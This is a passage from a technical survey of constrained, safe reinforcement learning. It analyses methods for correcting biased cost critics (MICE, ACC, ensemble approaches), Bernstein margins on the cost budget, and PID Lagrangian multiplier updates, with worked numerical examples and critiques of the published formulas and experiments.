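Here $u$ measures how sensitive the critic's network parameters are to a stored sample, and a high value indicates that similar data are scarce. A familiar, low-cost sample with $u = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.10, while an unfamiliar, high-cost one with $u = 3$ has a weight of 2.77. The cost estimate is therefore most conservative for unfamiliar, high-cost samples.

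A second step, refinement, moves the predictions for the most uncertain samples towards a distance-weighted average of costs at nearby, more certain samples. This improves the predictions only if cost changes smoothly between neighbours. A narrow hazard between two safe areas would get a target that is too low.

The published formulas also contain two apparent inconsistencies to check in the code. Minimizing the caution term as printed would lower the predicted costs of alternative actions, although the stated aim is to overestimate those costs. The refinement step appears to average stored one-step costs, while the critic is supposed to predict cumulative cost.

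Bethell and colleagues compared the slope of each critic's predicted cost map with the true slope on CarGoal2, a task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for a standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for theirs. The 83 percent improvement they report in their abstract is relative to the standard critic and comes from this task alone. The conservative critic's error was larger than the standard critic's, which supports their claim that uniform caution distorts the slope.

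The effect on costs is less clear. The abstract also reports about 40 percent fewer violations, and Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) specify in a short version with the same title that this is relative to an agent with no cost constraint. On that task, CarButton1, the average training cost was 9.50 without a constraint and 6.02 with the new critic. Agents with the standard and conservative critics had slightly lower costs, at 5.96 and 5.57, but earned less reward.

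After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten times and obtained these average costs:

| Task | Budget | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.80 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.20 | 27.00 | 20.30 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 0.00 | 7.90 | 15.90 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 0.00 | 14.10 | 13.60 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 3.12 | 2.98 | 2.45 |
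| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.50 | 16.00 | 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks, though its agent completed every run on the five tasks with a success measure. The standard critic's agent had zero cost on the button tasks but did poorly there, completing only half of its CarButton1 runs and none of its CarButton2 runs. Averages over ten runs are imprecise when costs vary this much, but an average cost of 20.30 against a budget of 5 does not look conservative.

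The way the agent chooses actions may contribute to the excess cost. When the predicted cost of its first choice exceeds a tolerance, the agent tries random variations and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The multiplier in this method follows realized costs, so it can respond to the excess only after it has occurred.

Bethell and colleagues also found that prediction errors generally increased with $u$, whereas the spread of the critics in *BCPPO* was almost unrelated to their error. So $u$ can help locate unreliable predictions, but knowing which predictions are likely to have larger errors is not enough to determine how large the margin should be.

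### Auditing a deliberately high estimate

A tester should log the mean prediction and the raised estimate separately for every test state. The mean should pass the bias test from the earlier sections. The raised estimate should be high enough to cover the true expected cost, and no higher than the designer intended. Checking only the difference between the raised estimate and realized cost can miss serious problems:

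| Bias of the mean | Average margin | Bound minus realized cost | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | An accurate critic with deliberate caution |
| −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 | An underestimate that the margin happens to cancel |
| −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | A shared error that the margin does not cover |
| +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 | An overestimate with extra caution on top |

In the second row, if the critics' standard deviation halves as training continues and their shared error stays the same, the bound falls 0.4 below the realized cost, equivalent to about 4 hazard steps per episode. A tester who checks only the current bound would miss this problem.

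An upper confidence bound is meant to cover a state's expected cost, so comparing it with single outcomes gives a misleading measure of coverage. In the earlier example, where a state leads to a cost of 10 one time in ten, a bound of 0.5 is above 90 percent of the outcomes but is only half the expected cost of 1.

In a simulator that can restore saved states, the tester can rerun the policy from each state and check whether the average realized cost is below the bound. This takes many reruns. Suppose realized costs have a standard deviation of 4 and the bound is 0.3 above the true mean in every state. With 100 reruns per state, the measured average would exceed the bound in 23 percent of states by chance. With 1,600 reruns, that would fall to about 0.1 percent.

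A less demanding test groups the states by their predicted bound and compares the average bound with the average realized cost in each group. It can miss individual states where the bound fails, but it will detect a margin that is too small near hazards and too large on open floor.

For CVaR, the tester must instead compare the predicted tail mean with the mean of the worst realized outcomes from the same state. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, 100 reruns provide only ten such outcomes. The quantile coverage test from the section on calibration uses all the outcomes and can show whether the predicted distribution is wrong before the tester relies on its tail.

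If the margin is part of the training target, the critic does not provide an unbiased estimate of the mean cost to test. The tester can train an additional critic on the same data with an ordinary target, without using it to update the policy or the dual variable. The difference between the two critics then estimates how much the margin has compounded. The extra critic may still look more accurate than an ordinary critic used for those updates, because the policy has not learned to exploit its errors.

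## Correcting the critic with realized costs

The margins in the previous section depend on a setting chosen in advance, such as $k$ in the upper confidence bound, so they can be too small or too large for the critic's actual error. An algorithm that records realized costs can measure this error during training and correct its estimates. Alternatively, it can leave the critic unchanged and lower the budget by the uncertainty in the measured cost.

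### How MICE raises predictions near past hazards

The artificial cost that Gao and colleagues add near past hazards, mentioned in the section on underestimation, is part of a method called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation). They call this cost intrinsic, and the method works as follows:

1. After each batch of episodes, the agent stores the states in which it incurred a real cost. Gao and colleagues call this store a flashbulb memory, after the vivid memories that people keep of shocking events.
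2. A fixed random matrix projects each state onto fewer dimensions. Such projections approximately preserve the distances between states and make the next step cheaper.
3. For each state in the training data, the algorithm finds the $k = 10$ nearest stored states and converts their distances $\ell_i$ into an intrinsic cost.
4. The critic's training target includes this cost, weighted by a factor $\beta$.

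The intrinsic cost and the new target are

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad y = c + \beta\,c^I + \gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a'),$$

with $\xi = 0.001$. If all ten stored states are equally far away, the formula gives these values before the normalization that Gao and colleagues apply:

| Distance to each stored state | Intrinsic cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.03 | 2.29 |
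| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

A stored state's contribution to the sum halves at a distance of about 0.032, so the result depends heavily on the units of the robot's sensor readings. Anyone applying the method to a new robot should check how far apart typical states are after the projection.

Suppose the robot is just outside a hazard, at a distance of 0.1 from ten stored states, and the critic predicts 3.0 for the next step. The ordinary target is 2.97. With $\beta = 0.2$, the intrinsic cost adds 0.19, which raises the target to 3.16. Bootstrapping accumulates these additions, so 50 steps beside the hazard would raise the prediction at the first step by about 7.5. Correcting a uniform bias of −0.79, as in the worked checkpoint, requires adding an average of only 0.0079 per step.

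Because the intrinsic cost depends on the state, MICE can raise predictions near hazards while leaving those for open floor almost unchanged. It can also respond quickly to rare costs. Once the robot has got stuck in the narrow gap, the memory raises the targets for all nearby states in the next round of training, whereas an ordinary critic has to pass the cost back one step at a time. But the memory contains nothing about a gap where the robot has never got stuck, so MICE cannot correct a critic that predicts zero cost there.

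Gao and colleagues argue that the memory also stops agents from forgetting old hazards and returning to them. That claim is hard to reconcile with their description of the memory, which holds unsafe states from the previous iteration's policy. If that policy avoided the gap, or passed through it without getting stuck, the next memory would not include it.

### How the correction grows and fades

The factor $\beta$ connects the intrinsic cost to the critic's measured error. Let $b_n$ be the critic's bias at update $n$ and $\eta$ its step size. Gao and colleagues start from a simple correction, which subtracts $\eta b_n$ from the next target. An underestimate makes $b_n$ negative and raises the target, while an overestimate lowers it. Solving for the $\beta$ that produces this change gives

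$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\!\Big(0,\ \gamma^n\Big(\beta_n - \frac{\eta\, b_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big).$$

If $\eta = 0.1$, $c^I = 1$ and the critic underestimates cost by 0.8, then, ignoring $\gamma^n$, $\beta$ rises by 0.08 at each update while that underestimate lasts. It stops rising when the predictions match realized costs, and it can stay positive to cancel an error that would otherwise return. Because $\beta$ can't fall below zero, MICE never subtracts cost from the critic's prediction, so it can undo its own addition but can't correct a critic that overestimates without it.

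The derivation applies to a single transition. If an implementation shares one $\beta$ across all states, dividing by $c^I$ can raise other states' targets too much. A state with $c^I = 0.1$ and the same underestimate would raise $\beta$ by 0.8, which adds 0.08 to that state's target but 0.8 to the target of a state with $c^I = 1$.

The rule also needs the true cost value, which is unknown during training. Gao and colleagues replace it with discounted cost returns from episodes just produced by the current policy. These returns are right on average but noisy. If their standard deviation is 4 and $\beta$ starts at zero, $\beta$ would average 0.16 after one update from a single return, even with a perfect critic. This happens because the floor on $\beta$ keeps the increases from high returns and discards the decreases from low ones. Averaging the error over many episodes before each update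 would reduce the effect.

The discount term $\gamma^n$ raises a more serious question. In the appendix, $n$ counts updates of the cost value function, not steps within an episode, and Gao and colleagues say that they added $\gamma^n$ to make the value function converge. But the rule applies it to a $\beta_n$ that earlier updates have already discounted. With no error feedback, the factors multiply:

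$$\beta_N = \gamma^{0+1+\dots+(N-1)}\,\beta_0 = \gamma^{N(N-1)/2}\,\beta_0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta$ falls below 1 percent of its starting value after 31 updates. If the intended rule was $\beta_n = \gamma^n \beta_0$, this would take 459 updates.

Error feedback delays the decay but does not prevent it, because $\gamma^n$ also multiplies the feedback. In the example with a constant underestimate of 0.8, a $\beta$ that starts at 1 rises to about 1.29 and then falls to about 0.05 after 100 updates. By then the correction has almost disappeared, although the critic's error hasn't changed. The printed algorithm has no line for updating $\beta$, so readers can't tell from it how often the rule runs in practice. Anyone reusing the method should log $\beta$ and check the code for a $\gamma^n$ term.

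### The two theorems

Gao and colleagues prove that the MICE critic converges to the true cost value. The proof assumes a finite problem, a lookup table with one entry for each state and action, and infinitely many visits to every entry. A neural network does not work like the lookup table, because changing one prediction changes others. The table also converges to a fixed value, while the true cost changes as the policy changes.

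Even for a lookup table, the theorem does not show that the intrinsic cost improves the estimates. The proof works because $\gamma^n$ drives $\beta c^I$ to zero, after which the standard argument for an ordinary critic applies, so an ordinary critic would converge under the same conditions. If a critic has a lasting error, as with the copied target code in the invented run, the error will remain once the correction has vanished, as the proof requires it to.

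A second theorem limits how far one policy update can exceed the budget. With a trust-region step limit of $\varphi$ and a largest expected advantage of $A_{\max}$, the bound is

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $I$ is the expected discounted total of $\beta c^I$. This is the bound for CPO with the budget reduced by $I$. In the earlier example, CPO's bound allowed an excess of about 140. An average intrinsic cost of 0.01 per step gives $I = 1$ and reduces that to 139. As $\beta$ goes to zero, so does $I$, and the advantage over CPO disappears.

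The proof also uses advantages computed from a value function of real costs alone. If the value function has learned the intrinsic cost too, the intrinsic cost's contribution to the advantages averages to zero under the current policy. MICE would still steer the policy away from remembered hazards, but it would no longer reduce the budget by $I$.

### The MICE experiments

Gao and colleagues built one version of MICE on CPO and another on PID Lagrangian. They tested the method on eight main tasks: four navigation tasks with a point or car robot and four running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a budget of 25. The baselines included PID Lagrangian, the projection method CUP, and Sauté and Simmer, which both aim for no violations.

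The learning curves show that MICE violated the constraint less than the baselines on the navigation tasks, with similar or higher returns. On the speed-limit tasks, Gao and colleagues report no violations during training and higher returns than Sauté and Simmer. MICE also kept costs lower than CPO did at comparable returns on two harder button-pressing tasks, and it adapted to budgets of 0 and 15 on PointGoal1.

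Each bias measurement used 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. One measurement could therefore take a tenth as many steps as the whole training run, so these episodes were almost certainly collected in addition to the training data. The bias of MICE approached zero, unlike that of the baselines.

A bias near zero has two possible explanations, because the MICE critic predicts real cost plus the intrinsic cost. If $\beta$ was still substantial, the critic must still have underestimated real cost, and the intrinsic cost happened to cancel the error. If $\beta$ had already faded, the critic was accurate without the intrinsic cost. Gao and colleagues do not include a plot of $\beta$ that would distinguish the two cases.

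To test whether MICE merely adds caution, they replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. All three constants lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3, as the section on underestimation noted. This may not be a fair test of caution, however. Gao and colleagues also describe the constants as additions to the cost value function. Adding $C$ to every value changes the one-step advantage to

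$$c + \gamma\,\big(V_c(s') + C\big) - \big(V_c(s) + C\big) = A_c - (1-\gamma)\,C.$$

Both versions of MICE multiply the average advantage by $1/(1-\gamma)$ when they predict the next policy's cost, so a constant $C$ lowers that prediction by $C$. A constant of 5 would therefore loosen the constraint by 5, and a constant of 3 by 3, which would explain the ordering of the violations. A more informative control would be to lower the baseline's budget until its realized cost matches that of MICE, then compare returns.

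In other tests, using more neighbours made the policy safer but slowed training. Removing the random projection also slowed training and did not improve costs or returns.

### Tuning one bias parameter from recent returns

The idea of correcting a critic with recent outcomes appeared earlier for reward critics. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with an algorithm that already has a parameter $\beta$ for making its estimates higher or lower. Their method, Adaptively Calibrated Critics (ACC), adjusts $\beta$ by the difference between observed returns $G_t$ and predictions over the latest $T$ steps:

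$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha_\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(G_t - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

If returns exceed predictions, $\beta$ rises and so do the critic's later targets. The targets still come from bootstrapping, so the noise in $G_t$ affects the critic only through the slowly changing $\beta$.

Dorka and colleagues applied ACC mainly to Truncated Quantile Critics, the reward method that COX-Q's truncation is based on. ACC varies the number of quantiles dropped per critic between 0 and 5, starting at 2.5, instead of keeping it fixed. It adjusts the number at the end of an episode if at least 1,000 steps have passed since the last adjustment. Each adjustment uses slightly more than 5,000 recent steps on average.

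On six simulated robots, with ten seeds each, ACC performed as well as the best fixed number of dropped quantiles for each robot, while no single fixed number did well on all six. The number ACC dropped settled at different levels on different robots and changed during training. More critic updates per environment step also improved ACC on all six robots, but gave mixed results for Soft Actor-Critic and another baseline.

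Dorka and colleagues measured accuracy by recording each prediction when the agent visited the state, before the critic had trained on that step, and comparing it with the return that followed. This method needs no extra episodes, and the critic cannot have memorized the outcome. It is less exact than evaluating a frozen checkpoint, because the policy may change before the episode ends. By this measure, ACC had a lower average error than any of the fixed choices.

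### What a cost version needs

A cost version can keep the same update rule, because $\beta$ should also rise when realized costs exceed predictions. The method of raising the estimate needs more care. As a general recipe, Dorka and colleagues suggest

$$\hat Q_\beta = \hat Q + \frac{\beta\,|\hat Q|}{K},$$

with a constant such as $K = 100$. A critic that predicts zero cost stays at zero for every $\beta$, so this recipe can't correct a blind critic. Dropping low quantiles has the same limitation when every quantile is zero.

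The recipe is also very sensitive to $\beta$ when it is used in the training target. For positive costs, it multiplies the next prediction by $1 + \beta/K$, so the effective discount factor becomes $\gamma(1+\beta/K)$. If costs arrive evenly and the critic predicts 2.40 instead of 3.19, $\beta = 0.25$ would correct the error. At $\beta = 1.02$, the effective discount factor exceeds 1 and the predictions grow without limit. The allowed range of $\beta$ therefore has to be narrow.

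Time limits can cause the correction to make the critic underestimate costs, which is dangerous. As discussed in the section on checkpoints, if a perfect critic predicts costs past the time limit, its estimates appear 0.25 too high on average when the robot is on budget. The feedback would lower $\beta$ until the estimates were roughly 0.25 below real costs, or 2.5 hazard steps per episode. When Dorka and colleagues measured accuracy, they left out the last 100 steps of episodes that reached the time limit. This reduces the average error from 10 percent to about 4 percent of the true value at $\gamma = 0.99$.

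Noise is another difficulty, because five thousand steps contain only five full episodes of the hazard task. With a standard deviation of 4 between episodes on the critic's scale, their average has a standard error of 1.8, more than twice the size of the −0.79 bias in the worked checkpoint. A single adjustment will often go the wrong way, so $\beta$ has to change slowly enough to average over many batches. But a slow $\beta$ will lag behind when the policy's costs rise quickly.

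Dorka and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased under certain conditions, but the main version of the proof assumes symmetric returns. Episode costs are usually skewed, with many zeros and a few large values. The update rule can still work with skewed costs because it responds to the average difference, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Choosing how many cost critics to count

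In 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed a cost version of this kind of feedback in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*. They first measured the bias of two cost critics on Hopper with a speed limit, fixing the multiplier at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Regardless of whether the algorithm used the lower prediction, the higher one or the mean, the estimates could be too high or too low depending on the multiplier. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the pull towards actions with underestimated costs is zero at $\lambda = 0$ and grows with $\lambda$. Because the multiplier changes during training, a fixed correction can be right at one stage and wrong at another.

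The method trains $N$ cost critics and uses an integer $K$ to decide which predictions enter the target. A positive $K$ drops the $K$ lowest predictions, and a negative $K$ drops the $|K|$ highest. To set $K$, the algorithm runs a test trajectory with the current policy, averages predicted minus realized cost along it, and passes the result to a PID controller like the one in PID Lagrangian. With positive coefficients, the printed formula would raise $K$ after an overestimate and make the overestimate worse, so the signs are worth checking in the code.

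Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected bias increases with $K$ if the critics have independent, uniformly distributed errors and all actions are equally good. In practice, shared errors limit the method. In the previous section's example, five critics predicted between 2.30 and 2.50 when the true cost was 3.2, so even $K = 4$, which keeps only the highest prediction, puts 2.50 into the target.

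Bootstrapping can raise the estimate further, but only in coarse steps. In this example, moving from $K = 3$ to $K = 4$ raises the next-state value by 0.025. If the critics kept the same spread in every state, that increase could compound to about 2.5, which is as large as the whole discounted budget.

Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithms outperform earlier methods on nine robot tasks with the same amount of interaction. The algorithms also average the critic over stored initial states when updating the multiplier, because the budget applies to whole episodes. The comparison with earlier methods therefore measures the combined effect of two changes.

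### Tightening the budget

If an algorithm takes the level of cost from real episodes, it can leave the critic uncorrected and allow for sampling error in the budget. Lim and Yoo, whose parallel training appeared in the section on checkpoints, require the estimated cost plus a margin to stay within the limit. The margin comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality. For $n$ independent values with sample standard deviation $S$ and possible range $R$, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

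$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term covers ordinary sampling noise. The second allows for rare, very large costs that the sample may have missed, so the bound needs no assumption that costs follow a normal distribution.

Suppose that $n = 4{,}096$, the standard deviation is 40, an episode can cost at most 1,000, and $\delta = 0.05$. The two terms are 1.70 and 2.10, so the margin is 3.8 and the robot may average no more than 21.2 measured hazard steps. The margin is much larger with fewer episodes:

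| Independent episodes | Bernstein margin | Margin under a normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.8 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| 4,096 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

With 100 episodes, the Bernstein margin is almost four times the budget, so no policy could pass. The normal approximation is more practical for small samples, but its margin can be too small when costs have a long tail.

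Lim and Yoo obtain thousands of values per update because each parallel environment supplies one ten-step segment. They multiply its cost by 100 to put it on the scale of an episode, so the range is again 1,000. They trained CPO on the point-robot task with this margin and eight seeds:

| Environments | Cost without margin | Cost with margin | Return without margin | Return with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
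| 2,000 | 27.1 | 17.4 | 14.6 | 9.6 |
| 4,000 | 26.3 | 18.2 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| 8,000 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| 16,000 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 23.5 |

The margin brought the average cost under 25 at every scale. It reduced the return by about a third with 2,000 environments and by about 1 percent with 32,000. The measured cost reductions, 9.7 with 2,000 environments and 1.9 with 32,000, are close to what the formula predicts. At the budget, the segment values would have a standard deviation of about 49 if hazard steps were independent and 156 if they always came in runs of ten. The margin would then be between 7.3 and 13.8 with 2,000 environments and between 1.0 and 2.6 with 32,000.

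More environments helped more than longer segments. Both settings used 80,000 steps per update and added Lim and Yoo's learned correction for earlier policies to the margin. 8,000 segments of 10 steps gave a return of 18.8 at a cost of 21.2, while 2,000 segments of 40 steps gave a return of 16.4 at a cost of 16.4. The margin depends on the number of independent values, and each segment counts as one value regardless of its length.

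The guarantee has limits that the average costs do not show. It applies to the policy that produced the batch, not the one the next update creates. Each update has a separate 5 percent chance of failure, which allows about 25 failures over the 500 updates in these runs. The theorem also assumes a known bound on how much earlier policies affect the starting states, but Lim and Yoo use the learned correction in place of that bound.

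The margin also does not account for critic error. When Lim and Yoo estimated cost from the critic instead of sampled costs, the same type of margin gave average costs of 24.6, 23.3, 26.2, 25.6 and 25.3 from the smallest scale to the largest. Costs exceeded the limit at the three largest scales. Adding environments reduces the sampling noise, and therefore the margin, but not the critic's bias. At a small scale, a large margin can hide that bias. Lim and Yoo say that accounting for critic error would require a further and possibly more conservative correction.

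One way to account for the critic's bias is to measure it on fresh episodes and lower the converted budget by the largest plausible underestimate. For the worked checkpoint's 100 episodes, that underestimate was 1.57. Subtracting it from the budget of 2.50 leaves 0.93, or about 9 hazard steps per episode. With 1,000 episodes and the same measured bias, the largest plausible underestimate would be about 1.04, and the robot could use about 15 hazard steps per episode. Neither adjustment corrects the critic's slope, and a policy that adapts to the lower budget may have a different bias, so the measurement needs repeating.

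### Fresh data and a fair test

The repairs differ in how much current-policy data they need and in which errors they can reach:

| Repair | Realized costs it uses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| MICE | The latest on-policy batch | Hazards missing from the memory, and a correction that fades |
| A cost version of ACC | About five recent episodes per adjustment | Errors that differ between states |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | One test trajectory per adjustment | Errors that all the critics share |
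| Bernstein margin on sampled cost | Thousands of independent values per update | The critic's slope |

A single parameter, such as $\beta$ in ACC, responds only to average error. The feedback would leave $\beta$ unchanged in the earlier example, where errors near hazards and on open floor cancelled out. MICE could in principle correct this pattern, but confirming that it did would require measuring the bias near hazards separately.

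The episodes used to fit a correction cannot also show that it works. Suppose an engineer uses 100 episodes to fit a constant that is added to the critic's predictions, so that the average prediction matches the average realized cost. The measured bias on those episodes is then exactly zero, even though the constant has a standard error of 0.4, equivalent to 4 hazard steps per episode.

Choosing the repair with the lowest measured cost also tends to underestimate its true cost, just as taking the lowest of several noisy cost estimates does. If ten settings all have a true cost of 25, and the engineer tests each on 100 episodes with a standard deviation of 40, the lowest measured average will typically be about 18.8. The engineer should freeze the chosen policy and critic, then run new episodes that were not used to set $\beta$ or the margin, or to choose the repair. The engineer should use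 these episodes to check the critic's bias near hazards as well as on average, and to compare the undiscounted cost with the original budget of 25 rather than the tightened one.

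## Changing how the multiplier is updated

Cost can swing above and below the budget even when the critic is accurate, because the ordinary multiplier update reacts too late. Several researchers have therefore replaced it with rules from control engineering, which adjust $\lambda$ to keep the cost at the budget. A better controller can stop the swings, but it acts on the cost signal it receives, so if that signal has a lasting bias, the true cost will still miss the budget.

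### The three terms of the PID update

The PID controller of Stooke and colleagues sets the multiplier from three quantities. With $J_k$ for the measured cost at update $k$,

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big),$$

$$\Delta_k = J_k - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\ J_k - J_{k-1}).$$

The integral term $K_I I_k$ adds up past violations. On its own, it is the ordinary multiplier with learning rate $K_I$. The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ responds to the current violation and turns negative when cost falls below the budget. The derivative term $K_D\partial_k$ responds to a rise in cost, even within the budget, and is zero when cost falls.

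Suppose the hazard robot has been exactly on budget with $\lambda = 0.5$, and its cost then rises and falls as below. The gains are $K_P = 0.02$, $K_I = 0.002$ and $K_D = 0.01$.

| Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.512 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.692 |
| 35 | 0.532 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.772 |
| 33 | 0.548 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.708 |
| 27 | 0.552 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.592 |
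| 22 | 0.546 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.486 |

The integral term rises until the fourth update, when the cost is almost back at 25. The full multiplier peaks at the second update, when the cost also peaks, and has dropped below 0.5 by the last row.

Adding the proportional term to the earlier oscillator, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to $\lambda$, gives

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} + \kappa K_P\,\frac{dC}{dt} + \kappa K_I\,(C-d) = 0.$$

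The middle term is damping, which the ordinary update lacks. With $\kappa = 5$ and the gains above, but no derivative term, each swing is 3 percent as large as the one a cycle earlier. Stooke and colleagues prove more generally that, for a policy with many parameters, proportional control adds a term to the damping matrix that acts along the cost gradient and never reduces the damping.

A two-sided derivative term would multiply the first term of this equation by $1 + \kappa K_D$, which is like making the weight on the spring heavier. Cost would change more slowly, but the damping would also have less effect. Stooke and colleagues use only the half of the derivative term that resists rises in cost, and they warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

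### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and updated it once per iteration from the undiscounted costs of real episodes. They tested proportional-integral control on four Safety Gym tasks with point, car and four-legged robots, averaging four runs for each setting. For each $K_I$ they compared no proportional term with $K_P = 0.25$ and $K_P = 1$, and they scored each run by adding up its violations over training:

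$$C_{\text{FOM}} = \sum_k \max(0,\ J_k - d).$$

On all four tasks, the proportional term lowered this total for every $K_I$ below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot had a cost limit of 50, it reduced most swings to the noise level when $K_I$ was above 0.0001. Returns stayed fairly high when $K_I$ was below 0.1.

A large $K_I$ removed the swings even without a proportional term, but it lowered returns. With $K_I = 0.1$, the multiplier jumped between extremes, and the policy alternated between learning almost only about reward or cost. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed steady enough for the robot to keep improving at the task.

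To test the derivative term, the team raised the cost limit on PointGoal1 from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. Derivative control made the cost climb gradually to the new limit and reduced the overshoot. It had the same effect on CarButton1, where the limit rose from 50 to 100.

The controller needs smooth measurements to work this well. In each iteration, Stooke and colleagues collected 128 steps from each of 104 copies of the environment, so only about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps finished. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, their average has a standard error of 11. They therefore smoothed the proportional signal with a moving average that kept 95 percent of its old value at each iteration. The data in this average are about 19 iterations old on average, and this delay weakens the damping when cycles are short. In the example with a 63-update cycle, each swing would shrink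 to 67 percent of the previous one instead of 3 percent. The delay matters much less if a cycle lasts hundreds of updates.

These results set a new state of the art for Safety Gym in 2020. They show that proportional control makes $K_I$ easier to choose within a task, but the gains were tuned by hand and may not suit another task.

### Later comparisons

The damping depends on $\kappa$, which nobody knows in advance. If the policy in the example reacted to $\lambda$ a hundred times more weakly, the same gains would leave 73 percent of each swing after a cycle. Rescaling the rewards also changes the gains that a task needs, because the best multiplier scales in proportion to the rewards.

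Stooke and colleagues proposed dealing with the reward scale by multiplying the cost gradient by

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}.$$

With this factor, training on PointGoal1 was nearly identical whether all rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The factor would also offset a critic that captures only 60 percent of every cost difference, because the smaller cost gradient makes $\beta$ larger. However, it cannot correct a critic that ranks actions in the wrong order, and it amplifies noise if the critic captures almost none of the cost differences.

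*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, another on-policy method, even after considerable tuning. On its car navigation task, both had an average task score of 2.91 during training. The mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the most costly 1 percent of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on a simulated robot arm.

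In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) first trained PPO agents with a wide range of fixed multipliers on four navigation tasks, using ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The best multiplier differed between tasks, and returns fell quickly as the multiplier rose above it. The ordinary update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. They attribute this to the very different course of training, so the path of $\lambda$ can matter as well as its final value.

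Spoor and colleagues' PID controller reduced the oscillations, but it did not consistently beat the ordinary update in stability or performance. They conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains. That choice is harder when there are several constraints. When *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several costs, only a narrow range of settings, around $K_I = 0.001$, kept costs fairly steady at their limits.

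### Integral windup

An integral term can grow far larger than necessary while cost is too high, and then take a long time to come back down. Control engineers call this windup. Suppose the hazard robot starts 40 hazard steps over budget and stays there for 50 updates. With $K_I = 0.002$, the integral term reaches 4.0, although 0.5 would hold the cost at the budget. If the cost then drops to 15, the term takes another 175 updates to return to 0.5, and the robot gives up reward during all of them.

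Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

$$I_{k+1} = I_k + w\,(\Delta_k - I_k), \qquad 0 < w \le 1.$$

This average can never exceed the largest violation, so it cannot wind up without limit. But it also forgets. Once the cost has been at the budget for a while, the average decays to zero, and so does $\lambda$. Training can therefore settle only where a lasting violation keeps the multiplier up:

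$$C - d = \frac{\lambda^*}{K_P + K_I}.$$

With $\lambda^* = 0.5$ and both gains at 0.05, the robot settles at 30 hazard steps. Zhang and colleagues criticize purely proportional control for this kind of steady error.

Their printed algorithm uses a different rule, $I \leftarrow I + w\max(0, \Delta - I)$, under which the average can rise but never fall. If the robot starts training 16 steps over budget and stays there long enough, $I$ reaches 16 and the integral term stays at 0.8 even after the cost falls. The proportional term then has to contribute −0.3, so the cost settles at 19. With the same gains, the robot ends up 6 steps under budget under this rule and 5 steps over budget under the other. Anyone using the method should check which rule the code uses.

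The evidence for the weighted average is one set of curves from CarGoal1 with a cost limit of 25. Proportional control alone earned little reward, an ordinary PID controller often violated the limit, and the weighted version did well on both. The update formula computes the violation from the cost critic's estimate, so critic lag could have caused some of the PID controller's swings. The experiment did not test for this.

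A simpler remedy is to cap the integral term. With a cap of 1.0, the robot in the example would need 25 updates to recover instead of 175, and the cost could still settle exactly at the budget. The cap must be above $\lambda^*$, or the multiplier can never become large enough.

### The augmented Lagrangian

CAL, the off-policy method of Wu and colleagues, adds a quadratic penalty on the excess cost to the policy's objective. The policy then weights cost by

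$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - c\,(d - \hat J_c)\big),$$

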